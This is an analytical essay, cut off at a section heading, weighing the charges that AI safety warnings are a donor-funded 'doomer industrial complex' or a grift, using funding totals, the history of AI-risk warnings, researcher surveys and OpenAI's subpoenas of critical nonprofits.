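# How AI safety researchers and writers answer the "doomer industrial complex" and "grift" charges

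## What the critics allege

AI safety organisations are nonprofits, research groups and campaigns that work to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Many worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some do technical research on how to keep AI systems under human direction. Others press for laws, and some want governments to halt the most advanced work.

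Much of their money comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI became a major cause later, particularly among "longtermists", who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Many people with these views also took jobs at the companies building AI (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind), which is one reason the dispute is so complicated.

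A handful of donors provide much of the funding for AI safety. The largest is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, partly funds another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has also donated. Sam Bankman-Fried was a donor until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. He was later convicted of fraud.

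### Sacks and the billion dollars

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, argued in a post on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster). According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the accusation alleges a $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruist billionaires, funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

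Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She lists hundreds that favour strict regulation or moratoriums, and she traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no grassroots. Sacks added his own claim that the money bought a publicity campaign and that the campaign changed what Americans think.

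Sacks supported the second part of his claim with a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

The same two figures appear in Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, and they don't support Sacks very well. They come from a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran in 32 countries in April and May 2024. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, not about extinction. The American figure had also risen from 35% in 2022, so if a campaign was turning Americans against AI in those two years, it was either failing or outweighed by something else. Optimism rose faster elsewhere, by eight points in Britain and ten in France, so a defender of Sacks could argue that the campaign may have held Americans back.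 But Americans were already among the least optimistic in 2022, and in 2024 they were between the Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%). Anyone who blames propaganda for the low American figure would also have to explain the low Dutch one.

There are more ordinary explanations for public worry about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives survey results in which 64% of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Only 31% trust their own government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are of cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. In Open Philanthropy's reply, a spokesperson said that AI has enormous potential and also poses unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports nonpartisan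 work on managing them.

None of this slowed Sacks down. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could lose America the AI race, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The grift charge

The journalist Taylor Lorenz made a blunter accusation in a newsletter, calling Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "anti-AI grifters". Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end. "Grifter" means swindler, which implies that the two warn for money, fame or career and don't believe what they say.

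The newsletter opens with a party for the book in Los Angeles. A publicist invited Lorenz and then withdrew the invitation because, by Lorenz's account, she was too critical of Silicon Valley. Lorenz calls the book "widely-panned" and says she doesn't cover the nuances of the AI industry much.

*I Hate Journalism's Culture Of Casual Calumny*, an essay published soon afterwards in reply, agrees with Lorenz that disinviting her from the party was silly and that she had every right to say so in public. It objects that instead of just telling the story, she took every available swipe, many of them unfair, at Yudkowsky, Soares and the people around them, in a style of journalism that puts accusation ahead of any level-headed attempt at understanding. The essay is right about the gap in the reasoning. A withdrawn invitation is evidence that the organisers are thin-skinned, but it has no bearing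 on whether two authors believe their own book. Showing that they do believe it would also take evidence beyond a complaint about journalistic manners.

Lorenz and Sacks are unlikely allies, since she writes as a critic of Silicon Valley's billionaires and he is a Silicon Valley investor who defends the industry from its critics.

### Four claims that travel together

Phrases like "doomer industrial complex" and "grift" usually carry some mixture of these:

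1. The people who warn do not believe their own warnings.
2. Donors' money decides which warnings the public hears.
3. AI companies spread fear in order to sell their products, or to win rules that protect established companies from competitors (regulatory capture).
4. The warnings are false.

A person can consistently hold any one of these and reject the rest, and different facts bear on each.

Private messages that contradict a person's public statements would be strong evidence of insincerity. What the person said before being paid to say it is also relevant, as is what they gave up to speak. A salary alone is weak evidence, because people are often paid to say things they believe. Some critics don't dispute sincerity, and a sincere person can still owe their audience to someone else's money. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben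 Goertzel discusses Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Goertzel allows that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but alleges that an organised EA network stage-managed the publicity.

Grant records provide some of the evidence on whether donors decide who gets heard. It is harder to establish whether reporters and legislators would have listened to the same people anyway, and whether experts with no such funding give the same warnings. Neither can be determined from a long list of grantees. Roytburg notes that the hundreds of entities on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate.

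Critics accuse the companies of using fear both to bring about regulation and to escape it. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the first charge, regulatory capture, in which fear leads to regulation, regulation makes it expensive to experiment with new models, and the rich incumbents never face real competition. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the second charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that talk of future extinction drew politicians' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes just as the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which the companies saw as a danger to their profits. Both charges could be true if the companies want rules about distant dangers in place of rules about present ones. The way to test this is to check which bills they supported and what those bills would have cost them.

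A third version of the charge is about investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. The timing is weak evidence, because a company that often issues warnings and often raises money will sometimes do both close together by chance. The article's better argument is that Amodei's proposed remedies are too modest for someone who believes civilisation may be a year or two from serious danger. That bears on his sincerity, though the writer then backs away from calling it hypocrisy and blames a race that no company can risk leaving.

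The claim about donors is also that philanthropists pay nonprofits to frighten the public about the AI companies, whereas the claim about companies is that they frighten the public themselves and profit from it. Critics often switch between these claims and, when pressed, usually connect them through Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the accusation that the safety movement promotes regulation that will favour Anthropic. Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, likewise argues that the doomers and the AI firms belong to the same overlapping funding networks.

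The overlap is real. Ough reports the investors' explanation that they put money in to help steer a company that presented itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI. Whatever their motives, the overlap is weak evidence that the groups serve the company's interests. Weiss-Blatt's own list includes groups that want moratoriums on advanced AI, which would be unlikely to benefit a company whose business is advanced AI.

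### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the others, though critics tend to present it as if it does. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A tobacco company could fund a study that happens to be correct. Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

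An argument similar to this fallacy is reasonable, however. Most people cannot check the technical case for AI risk themselves and have to rely on testimony, so the witness's incentives matter a great deal. The question is how much more likely the witness would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real. An expert with no stake in the matter would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it should move the listener's odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. The listener then learns that the expert's job depends on giving the warning, and that the expert would have given it 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is now no evidence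 either way, and the listener should return to 10%.

The estimated risk should return to 10%, and no lower. Learning that a witness was bought removes the support the testimony gave, but it doesn't make the testimony evidence of safety unless the witness would somehow warn more often when there was nothing to fear. Nor does it weaken any argument that the listener can check without trusting the speaker. The same discount applies to reassurance, including reassurance from a technology investor like Sacks.

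So the fourth claim needs evidence about AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, says the only question that matters is whether the book is right. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is an example of a relevant attack. The three published it on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world, so they have an obvious stake in the answer. But they criticize the book's arguments and evidence rather than Yudkowsky and Soares's motives, so a reader can judge the criticism without deciding which side has better motives.

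### September 2026

Critics repeated the charge much more loudly after Coxon's resignation, when dozens of members of Congress called for action on AI. Thayer saw the start of a sophisticated, well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had long been in preparation. He also joined other AI executives that month in calling for slower development. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Sacks had left the White House by then but still co-chaired the president's science council. He and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

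President Trump then took up the charge. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recounts that on 14 September he posted that the warnings were part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy, and grouped them with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments as hoaxes. The same day he told the podcast's conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks's argument the previous November had been about who was funding the fear, while Trump denied outright that there was anything to fear. He also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies, which is a fair question and an awkward one for anyone who thinks they are after regulatory capture.

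The Pentagon joined in with a post reading "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House reposted (Johnston, 2026). Johnston's article, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traces much of the backlash to accounts with ties to the industry and the administration. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called the ideology behind the safety push "pretty dystopian". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

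The following week a memo circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a copy and report that it was written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among the people who built the network. Some of the connections in the memo are real. For example, the husband of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. Much of the rest is guilt by association, including passages on abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds that the adviser never directly ties to Dario Amodei. He has denied being an effective altruist.

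Hostility to EA extends beyond Trump's circle. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. On the public fears that had prompted all this, Forlini cites a recent *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

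## Did the warnings come before the money?

The usual reply to Sacks is about dates. Set out in full, it goes:

1. If money produced the belief that AI might destroy humanity, nobody held that belief before the money arrived.
2. Some people did hold it before the money arrived.
3. So money did not produce the belief.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "the belief" could mean either the idea itself or the fact that thousands of people now hold it and some work on it full time. Old documents are good evidence about where the idea came from but much weaker evidence about why it spread. "The money" is also ambiguous, since Sacks means philanthropists' donations and other critics mean the AI companies' profits.

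### The dates

- 1951: Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want.
- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humanity need make. He added a proviso, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) picks out, that the machine must remain sufficiently controllable.
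- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with money from two private donors.
- 2002: The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end.
- 2012–13: Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a questionnaire that they sent to four groups of experts in these years. The experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.
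- October 2013: Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI. The record runs to 62 pages.
- 2015: Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in January, the first gift on that scale. Open Philanthropy added about $1 million in August. In December Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million.
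- December 2018: The journalist Kelsey Piper published a long explainer in Vox on the case for treating AI as a threat to humanity.
- 2021: Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

Bostrom published his list when Bankman-Fried was about ten, and the idea itself is older than any of the companies and more than sixty years older than the first large donations.

The individual cases are less clear. Yudkowsky has lived on donations for most of his adult life, so there is no long unpaid period in which to check his views. But his first donors were funding an institute whose purpose was to bring about superhuman AI quickly, and he decided only afterwards that this was dangerous.

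The largest funder came to the idea late and reluctantly. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and declined to recommend it to donors. He went on to run Open Philanthropy, and in 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. In his case, people who already believed in the risk persuaded the funder. A suspicious reader will notice that Karnofsky also took part in the October 2013 conversation, so a man with influence over a billionaire's giving was present when Amodei spoke. But Amodei was a biologist with no AI organisation to fund.

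Some people cite Piper's explainer as another early warning. It came well before the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT, but three years after the philanthropic money, so it doesn't rebut Sacks.

The chronology is weakest as a defense for Altman. He wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten months later he helped launch OpenAI, whose pitch to donors and recruits was that somebody responsible should build it first. He may well have believed his warning, since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and many people in his circle were reading it. But a calculating founder would have written the same post, so it doesn't show whether he was sincere.

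### Experts outside the companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger long sympathetic to AI safety, argues that the leaders of the big AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also argues that experts outside those companies are just as worried as those inside, and that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". He thinks the question is easy and calls the stories about a plot "clearly false".

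For the first claim, Alexander starts with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Both began warning the public in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Bengio but a little generous to Hinton, who by Alexander's own account had just quit Google. Still, Hinton had no product to promote once he left. LeCun, the only one of the three who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is a fair point against the idea that commercial interest always pushes people towards alarm, although three people are a small sample.

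David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar case to Canada's parliament, calling the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" (openparliament.ca). He said that he has worked in the field for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed and that the concerns go back decades. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

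All this works better against critics of the companies than against Sacks. A researcher who leaves a company for a safety nonprofit escapes the company's incentives but may face new ones, because such nonprofits often depend on the donors Sacks complains about. Answering him would require the opinions of AI researchers who were not chosen for their views.

The nearest thing to that comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. Alexander reports that over half of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and that 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. He describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

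AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the 2023 survey was run and says the other rounds were very similar. The team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six top venues, and paid those who took part. The invitation said the survey was about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

One version of the extinction question asked how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. Its 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with high estimates pulled up the mean. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction,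 depending on the question's wording. The majority that Alexander cites for 2024 may therefore not be much of an increase.

Because 85% of the invited researchers didn't answer, the frightened ones may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked this by looking at only the respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. I find it hard to see how enthusiasts could have produced that result, but it does rely on the estimates of people who had thought little about the subject.

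The people who supplied the 5% said they had barely considered the question, so the figure is weak expert evidence about the danger itself.

The figures over time are a better test of Sacks's claim. In 2016, respondents to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave a median chance of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The same question produced the same median in 2023, after safety funding had grown enormously. If donors were trying to buy AI researchers' opinions, they had very little effect. Support for safety research did rise, from 47% who wanted it to have more priority in the 2016 survey to 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But the later survey defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which a person with no fear of extinction could support.

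A team at University College London got a very different impression by asking researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Another 4% named the alignment and control of AI, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew around 10%. The response rate was apparently lower than Grace's (AI Impacts gives 4% for what seems to be the same survey). The results don't really conflict, though, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about something that is already happening. Many researchers will evidently acknowledge existential risk when asked about it, but few bring it up themselves.

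Some survey respondents objected to the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in one of Grace's surveys. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen. Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

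In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey came two months after Coxon's resignation was widely reported, so it's poor evidence that researchers reached their views independently of any campaign.

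### Does fear sell?

Critics of the companies say executives talk about extinction because it is good for business. The New Republic calls Amodei's January 2026 essay "a pitch deck" as well as a warning. A technology that could upend civilisation sounds like a good investment, and a company that presents itself as the responsible one gives customers a reason to choose it.

The 2013 conversation is strong evidence against the version of the charge in which Amodei made up his fears to sell a product, because he had no product then. His proposals are old too. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection, from the New Yorker, that OpenAI's president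 Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win, which suggests that Brockman, at least, saw no commercial value in it.

Other AI companies don't talk this way. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and the French company Mistral hasn't built its reputation on extinction warnings either. If fear were a generally good way to sell AI, companies this good at selling would probably use it too. Altman's talk of extinction became milder as OpenAI grew, and by late 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. In his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives soften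 their fears for the press.

This doesn't settle the matter for Anthropic. A young firm competing for safety-minded researchers and cautious corporate customers might profit from warnings that would only hurt Meta. But fear can be bad for Anthropic's business too. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is hostile to the executives but still notes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm.

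Kayser-Bril writes that tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research, and that the nuclear industry always played down the chance or size of a catastrophe. He concludes that AI executives have found a radically new strategy. A reader could equally conclude that they behave differently from other executives because they are actually worried.

He also argues that existential risk was missing from policymakers' lists until the companies promoted it, and cites American government documents from 2016. That is too strong, because officials already knew of the idea. The Obama White House's main report on AI that year described superintelligent machines escaping human control, with extinction as the worst case, but advised that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement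 on AI Extinction Risk*, asking governments to treat the danger as a global priority, and within months the president of the European Commission was repeating its words. Kayser-Bril's argument is better supported for that change. The companies did not invent the idea, but their chief executives' signatures probably helped persuade officials to take it seriously.

California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024, offers a test of the regulatory capture charge. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold well above what a start-up would have spent. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill, which would be surprising if they wanted regulation to protect them from small competitors. The capture theory fits Anthropic somewhat better, because it asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed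 its costs.

In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms* that over 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies had asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development. A slowdown would cost the leading companies a great deal. It could also preserve their lead, so the details of any such framework would matter more than the signatures.

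The dates do not answer the charge of distraction, which concerns the effects of the warnings. Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for them either way, just as opposition grows to data centres and to AI in classrooms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Legislators might respond differently, because they have limited time and can pass only so many bills.

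### The selection objection

Sacks's defenders have a better argument than his. Even if donors didn't create a belief, they can decide which of its believers get salaries and audiences.

Suppose 100 researchers worry most about extinction and another 100 worry most about surveillance (the numbers are invented). All of them are sincere and held these views before any donor took an interest. A philanthropist then pays 50 people from the first group to write reports and brief legislators full time. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, and each of the 50 has an old blog post showing that they held the same view before the funding. But legislators now hear about extinction far more often than about surveillance, and they may mistake this for the balance of expert opinion.

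AI Impacts, answering the suspicion that its survey is slanted to please funders, says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to flatter anyone. That is a decent defence of the survey's answers, but the easy funding is also a sign of which questions donors like to pay for. The London survey suggests that most researchers would have put a different worry first.

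Selection isn't corrupt in itself. A cancer charity funds people who think cancer is important, and nobody treats that as evidence of fraud. Selection also explains some careers much better than others. Hinton and Bengio were among the most cited scientists alive before they warned about extinction, and the press would have listened to them without any donor's help. Bengio did later start a safety nonprofit, LawZero, with money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among others, but he did so in 2025, two years after he began warning. By contrast, a 25-year-old policy analyst whose first job is at a donor-funded institute might be working on something else without the donors.

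The dates therefore show that neither donors nor AI companies invented the fear of AI, and they make it very hard to argue that Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Amodei adopted it for the money that came later. This defence doesn't cover people who joined the field after 2015, when paid jobs were available. Donors' money may also have drawn much more attention to one sincere worry than to others, and the companies may have found an old fear useful. The dates don't show whether the fear is justified, since Turing could have been wrong in 1951 and a belief's age doesn't make it more likely to be true.

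## Is the funding hidden, and how does it compare with industry money?

Sacks put the safety movement's money at $1 billion in 2025. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of $2.879 billion on her website, AI Panic. About $2.034 billion of that (71%) comes from Coefficient Giving.

### What the $2.879 billion counts

Weiss-Blatt added up past grants, transfers, recommended grants and commitments projected for 2026. She left out another $868.4 million, which would have brought the total to about $3.75 billion, so the total depends a good deal on what she chose to count.

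Adding up such entries can count the same money twice. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, which passes $8 million of it to a research group. Adding the two amounts gives $18 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. Recommendations can also lead to double counting, because a grant can appear once under the adviser who suggested it and again under the donor who paid. A compiler can remove the repeats only where both ends of the transaction are public.

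People inside the movement have the same trouble. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants or for somewhere to donate, warns that some money may appear in more than one of its rows. These are its estimates for six of the largest funders, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
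| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

The 2026 column is uncertain. For Longview, which mainly advises other donors, the compiler doubled half a year's growth. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is partly a guess based on its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The 2025 column is a little high in places. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that only about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million went to AI.

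With the smaller funders included, the digest's columns come to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, so a total that includes projections for 2026 may contain a lot of money that nobody had yet received. But Weiss-Blatt's number isn't absurd. The digest's two years alone add up to about $2.3 billion, and its compiler has no wish to embarrass the movement. Coefficient's share of the 2025 column is about 72%, almost exactly the share Weiss-Blatt found.

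Most of this money is recent. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017 and that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

Money an organisation has received is also different from money it has spent. In a post saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that her earlier totals of $500 million and $883 million had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. FLI's fortune came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin in 2021. It is fair to count that money as a resource, but wrong to count it as $665 million spent on campaigning.

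Sacks spoke of "propaganda money", but a funding total doesn't measure spending on propaganda. The grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include $4,132,488 to Epoch, which studies trends in AI; $775,000 to a laboratory at Berkeley; and $100,000 for a course there on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy gave more than $580 million towards building the field, including its 2017 grant to OpenAI. To work out what donors spent on changing public opinion, one would have to sort the grants by purpose, and the amount would be far below the total.

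Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, takes credit for some influence on policy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in 2024 that without its AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" after ChatGPT appeared. Critics who say that donors' money affects politics can cite him, though he thinks the effect was good.

Sacks's $1 billion is easy to confuse with three other figures, all for Coefficient Giving. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that was for all its causes. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes a July 2026 gift for global health. The third figure is the $1 billion that Coefficient is expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, according to the funder digest.

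### What the donors disclose

The best evidence against a secret network is that Weiss-Blatt, a critic, built her earlier totals from what she called publicly available data. Open Philanthropy published recipients and amounts, and many recipients also name their funders. For example, when the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced over $30 million in new commitments, it listed Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). In its statement to Roytburg about Sacks's claim, Open Philanthropy did not dispute that it funds this work. Its spokesperson called concern about AI's risks "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

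Some writers disclose funding right beside the material it could influence. Transformer is a newsletter on AI policy whose publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from FLI. In Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, the editor, Shakeel Hashim, quotes an FLI employee's attack on a bill and discloses the funding in the next sentence. He also says the employee is broadly right but "perhaps overstating it". One mild disagreement doesn't establish independence, but the disclosure lets readers judge the quotation with the funding in mind.

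Public records also let people correct mistakes, including the donors' own. Open Philanthropy staff once compiled examples of the organisation's employees and grantees criticising AI companies, to show that its money hadn't stopped them from doing so. The list included two writers from Future Perfect, the section of Vox where Kelsey Piper worked. A reader objected that Future Perfect had never listed Open Philanthropy among its funders. The staff checked again, found that Open Philanthropy had never funded it, and withdrew the examples. Critics who claim that Moskovitz's foundation paid for Piper's Vox articles are making the same mistake.

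The record has gaps, however. The funder digest's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 covers only public grants, and its compiler doesn't know the total for non-public grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy, and no regulator requires one. It has issued three downgrades, so its ratings aren't simply friendly, but the essay is right that an investor in a drug company could not fund the evaluator of its drug without declaring it.

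Intermediaries make funding harder to trace. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) says Open Philanthropy's money was "being laundered" through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology advisers in government offices. "Laundered" is unfair, because laundering means disguising where money came from, and reporters found the source without much difficulty. But a legislator who takes advice from a Horizon fellow may not know there is a reason to search a grants database for Horizon's funders.

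### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while Musk was suing it, OpenAI sought information about funding by subpoenaing at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary says in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the company was trying to expose conflicts of interest. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had backed Musk's side in court and that this raised questions about who was funding the group.

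Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, answered that Musk doesn't fund the group and has never spoken to it. The blogger thezvi reprints his account in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin concedes that if OpenAI had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". But a sheriff's deputy also came to his home with a demand for his private messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode filed an objection and refused.

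Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, had a similar knock at his door in Oklahoma. OpenAI wanted every document he had about its governance and investors. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quotes him as saying he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him.

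Calvin's distinction is right. A company that suspects a rival of paying its critics may reasonably ask those critics who funds them, but an advocate's messages to legislators about a bill are mostly evidence about the bill, not about funding. Still, the two men's answers were about Musk, and denying that he funds them doesn't disclose who does.

### Tarbell and the single donor

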